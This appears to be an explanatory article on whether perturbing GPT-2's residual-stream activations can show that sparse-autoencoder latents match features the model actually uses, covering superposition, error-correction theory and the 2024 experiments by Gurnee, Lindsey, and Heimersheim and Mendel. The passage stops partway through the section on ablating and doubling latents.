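# Whether perturbing neural activations can validate sparse-autoencoder features

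## Features, superposition, sparse autoencoders and activation perturbation

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers in between represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the entries look meaningful to people. For example, one might be active on French text and another on mentions of dogs. Researchers disagree about whether the language model itself uses those entries. One proposed test is to push the model's internal state along an entry's direction and measure how strongly the later layers respond.

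### The residual stream and feature directions

The internal state in question is usually the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture of the language models discussed here, each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map, does a computation, and adds its output back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate through it. The vector has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments below, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

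The individual coordinates of this vector have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and made the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. So if the stream has meaningful parts, we should look for them among all directions, not just the coordinate axes.

The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a formula. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write an activation $x$ as

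$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias vector, $d_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that feature is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. (A text about tax law involves few of the things a text could be about.) The hypothesis does not require the features to be simple functions of the input. Detecting sarcasm may take a great deal of nonlinear computation; the claim is only that the result then sits in the stream as a multiple of a fixed direction. Part of the appeal is practical: a later layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step, by taking a dot product.

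The literature uses "feature" both for what the model represents and for what an SAE finds. Here, a feature is a hypothesised unit of information that the model itself represents and uses. The units that an SAE learns are called latents, and the question is whether any of them match features.

### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, and a model of general text presumably represents many more things than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store sparse features in too few dimensions and found that the networks fitted the extra features in by using non-orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such features because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

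The price is interference. Suppose a layer reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $d_i$. Leaving out the bias, it gets

$$\langle d_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle d_i, d_j\rangle f_j$$

and everything after $f_i$ is a spurious contribution from other features whose directions overlap with $d_i$.

The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors at 120° to one another, so each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. Feature strengths are zero or positive. The dot product of the activation with each vector passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

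| Active features, each at strength $t$ | Raw readings on features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | $t,\ -t/2,\ -t/2$ | $t,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| Features 1 and 2 | $t/2,\ t/2,\ -t$ | $t/2,\ t/2,\ 0$ |
| All three | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |

When one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly. When two are active, it identifies both but halves their strengths. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none are, so no readout can tell the two cases apart. The arrangement works if features seldom occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much to the theory.

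The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses this example, also gives the general limit. For $N$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, with $N > n$, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs come to at least $N(N-n)/n$, so interference can be redistributed among the vectors but not eliminated. For three vectors in a plane, the minimum is 1.5. The arrangement above reaches it, since its six ordered pairs contribute $\tfrac14$ each.

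The nonlinearity is also essential. Shi and colleagues consider two on/off features that are stored in opposite directions on a line and are each active independently with probability $p$. A ReLU readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are.

All this concerns how a network stores features. Computing new features from overlapping ones is harder, because interference from one step can carry into the next unless something suppresses it.

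It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models, even though the term "superposition" is widely used. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call the existing evidence indirect and say it comes mainly from the success of SAEs at extracting interpretable directions. This makes the reasoning circular, because superposition is also the reason for expecting SAEs to find features.

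### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation $x$ at one place in the model for each token, and fit two maps. The encoder converts the activation into a much longer vector of latent activations $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from them:

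$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, u_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a column of the decoder matrix, the decoder direction of latent $j$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set out this standard version, in which the directions have length one and training minimises, over all the recorded activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

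The reconstruction term penalizes the encoder for losing the content of the activation. The sparsity term, the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, penalizes describing every token with a small amount of every latent. Fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents training from reducing the sparsity penalty by simply shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $u_j$. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which decompose activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, prevent this by weighting the penalty by the length of each direction instead.

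L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the latents don't capture, and in practice it is never zero. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on L0 instead of on the sum of latent activations, including those in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a Gemma Scope set with about 16,000 latents after each of 26 layers, 425,984 in all.

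The decoder formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, but this doesn't show that the $u_j$ are the $d_i$. The SAE's architecture produces a decomposition of this form whether or not the model has features of that kind, and the training objective doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activation. The usual scores offer limited reassurance. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

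*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no amount of training on an unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

### What it means for a latent to be real

Someone who calls a latent real may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the latent describes structure in the data, meaning that it is active on a recognisable kind of text and that the activations vary along its direction. Another is that changing the latent changes what the model does. The strongest, and the one that must be true for the latent to be a feature, is that the model's computation uses the latent's direction as a unit.

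An SAE latent can fit the activation data without matching a feature that the model uses in its computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, gives an example. Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Its features are then red, blue, square and circle. An SAE with four latents trained on these activations could learn those four features, with two active for each object, or it could learn one latent for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active for each object. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty leads the SAE to learn the combinations.

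If the four feature directions are orthogonal and each present feature has strength 1, a red square is $d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}}$. With the model's own features as the dictionary, L0 is 2 and the latent activations sum to 2. A single "red square" latent pointing along $(d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$ gives the same reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and an activation of about 1.41. The combined latent therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty uses L0 or the sum of activations.

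The resulting latent is active only on red squares, so a human labeller would give it the top score. Pushing the activation along it also raises both the colour reading and the shape reading. But no later layer detects red squares. The SAE can make the opposite error too. In a larger space of combinations, the separate properties can be the sparser description even if the model uses the combined ones. The essay argues that sparsity at a single layer gives no information about whether the model uses the separate properties or the combinations.

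Other mismatches follow the same pattern. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a single punctuation feature may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs covering a circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents, one for each arc. The number of arcs depends on the size of the SAE, not on the circle.

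One commenter on the Apollo essay argued that none of this matters in practice, because if the SAE has found "red square" and "red circle", one can add up their downstream effects to recover "red". The commenter saw a description that people can read as the real goal. The reply was that the same argument would justify using the network's raw coordinates, from which every feature can also be pieced together, and that the whole task is to find the right pieces. The commenter has a point if the goal is a rough readable summary, but the reply seems right if the goal is to understand how the model computes.

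Evidence for one of the three claims is not automatically evidence for the next. Researchers often find latents by ranking them by how closely their activity tracks some behaviour across ordinary prompts, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that such a ranking leaves open how much a given edit would change the output. Ordinary prompts only show how the model responds to the variation they contain. Levers are not automatically units either. A unit of the model's computation should not depend on the random seed used to train the SAE, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that picking latents for their large ablation effects (the change in output when one removes the latent's contribution) often yields latents that do depend on it, and that mostly reconstruct the direction in which the activations vary most.

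Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), however, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which many had suspected were artifacts of training. When they removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained new SAEs, fewer new dense latents appeared, so the density seems to come from the residual stream. They conclude that such latents have functional roles in the model's computation. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the more basic possibility that not every mechanism in a model breaks down into directions with a specific function, in which case some latents would have nothing to match.

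### Perturbing an activation

An SAE learns from a body of text, and the people who judge its latents usually do so by looking at more text of the same sort. If a latent exists because a concept is common in the text, and the model makes no use of the concept, this procedure will not expose it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gave this worry as a motive for their experiments: they wanted evidence about latents that did not depend on a dataset. A footnote in the Apollo essay gives a further reason to want it: which latents an SAE finds depends heavily on the data used to train it. Comparing latents with known concepts, as Makelov and colleagues do, helps for tasks that researchers already understand, but someone has to supply the concepts. A perturbation test needs only a prompt, a direction and the model. (It is not wholly free of data.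 The prompt comes from somewhere, and so do the activations from which experimenters build their comparison directions.)

In the experiment, researchers run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position; this is the base activation $x$. They choose a direction $d$, such as the decoder direction of a latent, and a size. They compute the changed vector, overwrite $x$ with it (activation patching), and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare the outcome with the undisturbed run and repeat for larger and larger sizes.

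There are two common ways to apply the change. Lee and Heimersheim add a multiple of a unit vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The size of a perturbation is its length $\alpha$. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim measured an average distance of 81.59 between two real activations, so $\alpha = 5$ is a small change and $\alpha = 80$ is about as large a change as swapping in the activation of an unrelated text.

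Adding a vector generally alters the length of the activation as well as where it points, and a response could come from either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore rotate the activation towards $d$ and hold its length constant:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \lVert x\rVert\, \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}, \qquad d_\perp = d - \frac{\langle d, x\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\, x$$

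The vector $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to the base activation $x$. The perturbation's size is now an angle $\theta$, where 0° leaves the activation unchanged and 180° turns it into its opposite. This moves the activation a distance of $2\lVert x\rVert \sin(\theta/2)$, which is about two thirds of its length at 40°. The rotation discards any part of $d$ parallel to $x$, so for some directions the two methods test noticeably different things.

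Experimenters tend to perturb early and measure late, because the response has a more distinctive shape when more layers lie in between. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb at layer 2 and read off at the second-to-last layer, avoiding the last one because it behaves atypically. Three measures are in use. The KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities $p$ of the undisturbed run with the probabilities $q$ of the perturbed run:

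$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. The other two measures compare the late-layer activations $y$ and $y'$ of the two runs. The L2 distance $\lVert y' - y\rVert_2$ is nonzero whenever the activations differ, even if the predictions do not, but its scale varies widely from prompt to prompt. The cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between $y$ and $y'$, does not depend on their lengths.

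As the perturbation grows, the response often stays near zero at first and then climbs. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau, and a direction along which the climb starts unusually early is called a sensitive direction. To summarize this curve, Heimersheim and Mendel record the perturbation size at which the KL divergence passes 0.5, while Lee and Heimersheim average the KL divergence over about two million tokens at each perturbation size. These numbers mean little alone, because a latent's direction can only be sensitive relative to other directions. Before comparing directions, one also needs a reason to expect a feature to stand out.

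## Why computing in superposition should require error correction

Interference is a greater problem for a network that computes in superposition than for one that only stores features, because errors from one step carry into the next. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how an idealised network could compute this way without errors building up. The perturbation test is based on the inference that if a network removes small errors from its activations, it should also remove small changes that an experimenter makes to them.

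### Computing every pairwise AND

The model has $m$ features. Each is either present (1) or absent (0) on a given input, and at most $s$ are present at once. The activation is the sum of the direction vectors of the features that are present. The task, called universal AND, is to compute for every pair of features whether both are present. The network consists of multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU.

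One neuron can compute the AND of two features, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, 20,000 features would need 199,990,000 neurons.

Sparsity allows a design with fewer neurons. Suppose first that each feature has its own input coordinate. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the $m$ features, including each feature with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons, and set every bias to $-1$. Each neuron then outputs the number of features present in its subset minus one, or zero if none are present. To test whether features A and B are both present, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both, of which there are about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$.

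If A and B are the only features present, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If only A is present, the average is 0. Errors come from other features. When A and C are present and B is absent, any of these neurons that also has C in its subset outputs 1. Such neurons make up a share $p$ of those in the average, so the reading for "A and B" is about $p$ when it should be 0. Since $p$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, enough neurons will bring the error below any chosen $\varepsilon$.

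The number of neurons required is $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$, where the tilde means that powers of $\log m$ are omitted. The proof uses $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, up to a constant. For 20,000 features, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a constant of 1, that is about 370 million neurons, more than one per pair of features. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with $m$, but it doesn't show what a network of GPT-2's size can do.

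Here, the computation succeeds if a fixed linear read-off recovers every AND to within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. This is stricter than requiring a plane that separates inputs where a feature is present from those where it is absent. Hänni and colleagues prove that features can be separable in that weaker sense and still lie so close to the plane that no MLP layer could make their AND separable. To compute with features, a network needs a margin between "present" and "absent", and interference reduces that margin.

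### How errors grow with depth

When the input features are themselves in superposition, the readings contain interference from the start. A single layer can tolerate this, but a long sequence of layers may not. Suppose the inputs to the one-neuron AND should be 1 and 0, but both readings are too high by $\delta$. The neuron then outputs $2\delta$ instead of 0. In the worst case the error doubles at every layer, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten layers. Hänni and colleagues describe the growth as potentially exponential. To counter it, they alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only reduce the error.

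A clean-up layer reads every feature with a dot product and writes each one to its own random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, with random signs. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2. The rounding function is a staircase of ReLUs, and its step from 0 to 1 is

$$3\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big]$$

The layer's output is exactly 0 for any $x$ below $\tfrac13$ and exactly 1 for any $x$ above $\tfrac23$. An input of 0.1 or 0.2 therefore does not affect the output. Between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ the slope is 3, so the layer triples differences between inputs in that range.

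The clean-up can fail if three or more present features share a neuron and push its sum outside the range of the staircase, or if the small reading errors at a neuron add up to more than $\tfrac13$. The first failure is rare when few features are present. Each neuron receives contributions from about $m/\sqrt{sd}$ features, and because the signs are random, the total error grows only as the square root of that number. If each reading is off by about $1/\sqrt d$, the total stays small as long as $m$ is below roughly $d^{1.5}$. For 768 dimensions, $d^{1.5}$ is about 21,000, though the theorem again leaves out logarithmic factors.

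| What the network does | Size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, one input coordinate per feature | $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons | $s$ fixed, $m$ large |
| All pairwise ANDs, input features in superposition | $\tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons | $s$ fixed, $\varepsilon < 1$ |
| One clean-up layer | $d$ neurons for up to $\tilde O(d^{1.5})$ features | Input error $\tilde O(1/\sqrt d)$; the layer divides it by a power of a logarithm |
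| Any sparse circuit of $L$ layers with $m$ gates each | $\tilde O(m^{2/3}s^2)$ neurons in each of $2L$ layers | At most $s$ values are 1 at every stage; fails on a negligible share of such inputs |

These bounds come from the theorems in Hänni and colleagues' paper. Their abstract gives $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$ neurons for the second task, but the theorem gives $\sqrt m$.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, limit errors by a similar method. They encode each feature as a random string of zeros and ones and decode it by averaging over the positions of its ones. Absent features give readings of order $1/\log m$, and a threshold at $\tfrac12$ recovers the original values exactly. Because each stage outputs exact values, any number of stages can follow one another. The construction computes any $m'$ chosen ANDs with $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons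 if at most two features are present at once.

Adler and Shavit also prove that, at a constant number of bits per parameter, computing $m'$ chosen ANDs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons. So $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, although they could store exponentially many. Universal AND can use fewer neurons because the limit comes from counting the parameters needed to select one set of ANDs among many, and there is only one set of all pairs. Because the proof only counts possible functions, it would apply to any architecture, but it doesn't show how a network handles interference.

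### Interference at the width of GPT-2 small

The interference between features depends on how many are present at once. Suppose 20,000 feature directions are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and $k$ features are present with strength 1. The dot product of two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, about 0.036. The reading on an absent feature is the sum of $k$ such dot products, so its standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{k/768}$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution for direction vectors with normally distributed entries, which have nearly unit length. Given the activation, the readings on absent features are independent normal draws whose spread depends only on the activation's length.

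Now let the next layer count a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

| Features present | Standard deviation of the reading on an absent feature | Expected number of absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1,650 |

With ten features present, the threshold usually returns exactly the right ten. With a hundred, it misses about eight and adds 1,650 false ones. If the layer writes all of these at strength 1 along new random directions and the next layer repeats the procedure, about 7,900 features pass the threshold. The procedure therefore corrects errors when few enough features are present, but multiplies them above a certain density. Even at $k = 10$, one false activation would appear about every nine layers. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces that to about one every 700 layers, while missing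 few more features.

These numbers pose a difficulty for the theory because Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that a real activation has around 100 active features out of some 20,000, typical figures for an SAE. Choosing the directions more carefully would hardly help, because the limit on overlaps given earlier implies that the mean squared overlap of 20,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions can be at most about 4% lower than for random vectors. A model could still give small overlaps to features that tend to occur together, or read features with a better method than one dot product and one threshold. SAEs may also overstate how many features are active.

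Computing ANDs is more demanding than recovering the features. Li and colleagues calculate the number of dimensions that one layer needs to get every pairwise AND right with high probability, if each AND has its own output neuron. With the best choice of bias it is, to first order,

$$k\,(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$$

In the finite-size version, a standard normal variable exceeds $\lambda_1$ with probability $1/k$ and $\lambda_0$ with probability $1/(m-k)$. For 20,000 features, this gives about 600 dimensions when 10 are present and about 11,800 when 100 are present. Errors also cluster, because one absent feature with an unusually high reading can spoil its ANDs with many partners.

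### The two predictions

In the case with ten features present and a threshold at 0.5, adding a vector of length $\alpha$ in a random direction to the activation changes each feature's reading by about $\alpha/28$, because the square root of 768 is 27.7. For the absent features, this is equivalent to having $\alpha^2$ more features present. A random vector of length 0.5 therefore adds as much interference as a quarter of a feature. It raises the standard deviation of the interference from 0.114 to 0.116, and the threshold almost always removes its effect completely. The first prediction is therefore that a real activation should sit on a plateau, where small perturbations have very little effect on later layers.

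If the experimenter instead pushes along the direction of one absent feature, that feature's reading rises by the full $\alpha$ and crosses the threshold when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.5. Later layers then compute as if the feature were present. A random push must be about 1.6 long before the expected number of false activations reaches one. The second prediction is therefore that the response should begin at a shorter push length along feature directions than along random ones.

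The predictions about robustness and sensitivity are compatible because they describe different parts of the same curve. A push of 0.2 along a feature direction also has no effect, because it is still under the threshold. The plateau extends in every direction from the activation, but its nearest edges are in the feature directions. Testing only very small pushes would therefore reveal no difference between feature and random directions, while testing only very large ones would show an effect in every direction.

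Heimersheim and Mendel derived both predictions from error-correction thresholds in this way. They had no list of features, so they used the direction from one real activation towards another, reasoning that it concentrates the change in relatively few features. The numbers above suggest that this is a much weaker test, because the prediction is less sharp for combinations of many features than for single ones. If each activation contains ten features, the difference between them involves twenty and has a length of about 4.5. A push of length $\alpha$ along it changes each of the twenty by only $\alpha/4.5$, so moving each by 0.5 takes a push of 2.2. A random push of that length already produces three or four false activations.

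The argument for the first prediction also has a gap, at least as a contrast between real and artificial activations. Heimersheim and Mendel expected real activations to have plateaus and vectors drawn from a normal distribution to lack them. With random feature directions, however, the interference on absent features depends only on the length of the activation. A random vector as long as a real activation with ten features produces the same small readings on all features, almost none of them near the threshold, so it should also sit on a plateau where no feature is present. Predicting a difference requires the further assumption that training has arranged the directions so that real activations stay further from the thresholds than arbitrary vectors do. This assumption is plausible, but the constructions do not establish it.

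### From the toy model to a language model

The flat steps of the staircase depend on features being all-or-nothing. The layer can then safely turn a reading of 0.9 into 1, because the difference is only noise. If a feature can be present to any degree, that difference may be information, and removing it would then do damage. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that graded features may be common in real networks.

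For such features they describe a different rule, in the context of SAE design. It sets a reading to zero if it is below $\varepsilon$ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Under this rule absent features still have a flat region around zero, but any change to a present feature's reading passes through in full. A random push of length $\alpha$ changes the readings on the $k$ present features by a combined $\alpha\sqrt{k/768}$, which is about 11% of the push for ten features and 36% for a hundred. The plateau would then be a gentle slope. Pushing along a feature that is already present should produce a response immediately, with no plateau. Anyone testing SAE latents therefore needs to know whether each latent is active on the prompt.

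Sparsity is a harder condition to meet. Adler and Shavit extend their construction from two present features to $v$, but this introduces a factor of about $v\,2^v\log m$. For ten features $v\,2^v$ is around 10,000, and for a hundred it is greater than $10^{32}$. Nobody has shown that other constructions can't avoid this factor, but it makes this construction's guarantee useless at the densities reported for SAEs. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

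Heimersheim and Mendel wrote that the toy models seem to imply a need for error correction. The theorems show only that error correction is sufficient, in that a network with clean-up layers can compute deep circuits in superposition. Neither Hänni and colleagues nor Adler and Shavit prove that a network without these layers must fail.

The best evidence that error correction is necessary comes from attempts to build deep constructions with too little of it. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended the theory from logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. A commenter calculated that the noise was acceptable after one layer but grew too much from layer to layer, and Apollo later added a note saying that some of the mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) confirms that the errors grow too large over several layers and changes the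 construction to prevent this. In *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), six pairs of neurons together carry the signal that a small circuit is switched on, and applying ReLUs to the average makes the signal more resistant to noise.

A network with many successive steps in superposition therefore probably needs some way to suppress interference. But a language model might do only a few steps in sequence on any one set of features, or it might tolerate errors, since it has to predict text well on average and can do that even if it gets many ANDs wrong. Finding no plateau in a perturbation experiment would therefore make computation in superposition less plausible but wouldn't refute it. A positive result wouldn't prove it either, because both effects could also appear in a model without superposition, as Lawrence Chan, a coauthor of the paper by Hänni and colleagues, pointed out in a comment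 to Heimersheim and Mendel.

It is also unclear whether training produces such mechanisms. Hänni and colleagues give one reason to think it might. They prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs of sparse inputs readable. But this also means that a concept can be readable from an activation even when nothing in the network uses it. They therefore advise caution about how many of the units that SAEs identify play an active part in the model's computation.

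Results from small trained networks are mixed. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes both inputs of an AND to a set of neurons reserved for its output, later appeared in toy networks trained by gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks trained on the universal-AND task, found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions are sparse. A trained network may therefore solve the task without resembling the design behind the predictions.

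The longest dispute concerns a network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025). The naive solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error than that, which looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that their solution might depend less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

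Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the set-up. The network embeds its 100 inputs along fixed random directions that overlap slightly, so its residual connection carries a little of each input into the outputs for the others. This effectively adds an unintended mixing matrix to the training target. The advantage over the naive solution grew with the size of this matrix and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed it. A solution built from the mixing matrix alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses but did not match the trained network. This is strong evidence that the network used the mixing to lower its error, and that the low error therefore showed little about whether 50 neurons can learn to compute 100 functions.

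A reply, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), removes the residual connection and changes the loss. Training with squared error produces the naive solution, but with the fourth power of the error, the network probably does compute in superposition. Higher powers penalize a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. Suppose that ignoring a function produces an error of $e$. Spreading the error evenly over all 100 functions then gives a lower loss than computing half of them exactly and ignoring the rest if each error is below $0.71e$ under squared loss, or below $0.84e$ under the fourth power. Whether a network learns to compute in superposition can thus depend on the loss, and language models are trained with neither of these losses. The original network also has only one MLP layer, so interference has no later layer in which to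 grow, and success on such a task cannot show whether training produces error correction.

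## The first perturbation tests on GPT-2, March to July 2024

Experiments on small trained networks did not settle whether training produces error correction. A more direct approach is to disturb the activations of a trained language model and see how it responds. Three studies did this between March and July 2024. Only the last, by Heimersheim and Mendel, set out to test the theory. In the earlier two, Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey wanted to know how far to trust SAEs.

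### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

Gurnee published *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* in March 2024. He tested whether a reconstruction that is close to the original activation also has a similar effect on the model's predictions.

He ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. At one layer at a time, he replaced every residual-stream activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$ and computed the KL divergence from the undisturbed predictions. The SAEs, which Joseph Bloom had trained, had 32 latents per dimension, or 24,576 at each layer. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance:

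$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \lVert \hat x - x \rVert\, r$$

Here $r$ is a unit vector in an isotropic random direction. If reconstruction errors behaved like random noise, both replacements would change the predictions equally. Instead, the reconstruction gave an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and raised the loss on the true next token two to four times as much. Lee and Heimersheim later repeated the comparison with several SAEs and confirmed that reconstructions do more damage than isotropic noise.

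Gurnee ruled out some simple causes. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals because the sparsity penalty favours small latent activations, but shortening $x$ to the length of $\hat x$ without changing its direction hardly affected the predictions. The whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens weren't responsible either. He also replaced the activation at token 32 alone, in case SAE errors on neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up while independent random errors do not. The KL divergence at tokens 32 and 33 was still more than twice that of the random replacement, except at token 33 when he intervened at layer 11.

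Individual reconstructions varied widely around the average. At one token position in layer 6, Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points at the same distance. Many did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers. Rare tokens did not have larger gaps than common ones, and Gurnee found no other obvious pattern.

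For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. A lower ratio is partly expected, because the residual stream contains the summed outputs of all earlier layers, so replacing it disrupts much more of the model's computation than replacing one layer's output. One commenter got a different result, finding that random perturbations to the output of GPT-2's first attention layer had a very large effect. The commenter had matched the angle of the SAE's error instead of its length, and thought that both results could be correct because that layer is unusually fragile.

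Gurnee wrote that he did not know why the errors were so damaging. In several of his hypotheses, the SAE drops information that the model uses. GPT-2's position embeddings, for example, span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active latents just to record a token's position. Nested concepts create a similar problem. A mention of Central Park is also a mention of New York City, New York State and the United States, and the model may represent all of these at once. The sparsity penalty then encourages the SAE to leave some out, even if later layers would do better with a noisy version of them all. Gurnee also considered nonlinear features, undertrained SAEs, the use of nearly the same L0 and width for every layer, and the possibility that GPT-2 is unusual.

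*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* supports the view that the errors are systematic. It reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. This result doesn't depend on comparing the error with a random direction.

Gurnee recognised that the comparison with a random direction was the weak point of his result. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations lie in a 500-dimensional subspace and the other dimensions have little effect on the model's output. Half the squared length of a random perturbation then falls outside the subspace. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so a random perturbation would have half the effect of an equally long reconstruction error lying wholly inside the subspace, which alone gives a ratio of 2. For the same mechanism to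 give a ratio of 4.5, GPT-2 would have to respond to only about 170 of its 768 dimensions. Lee and Heimersheim's later work with more realistic random directions favours this explanation, though less clearly at some layers than at others.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about individual latents. A strong response to the reconstruction error suggests that the SAE may be missing features, but its latents could still match real features. Testing the latents requires changing them directly.

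### Ablating and doubling latents

Lindsey did this a month later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results. His model was not GPT-2 but a transformer with four layers, and he trained an SAE on its residual stream after the third. For each latent, he took a sample of tokens on which it was active, multiplied its activation $z_j$ by 0 or by 2, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. With $u_j$ as the latent's unit decoder direction, the two changes are

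$$x \to x - z_j u_j \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad x \to x + z_j u_j \quad \text{(doubling)}$$

They have the same length and point in opposite directions.

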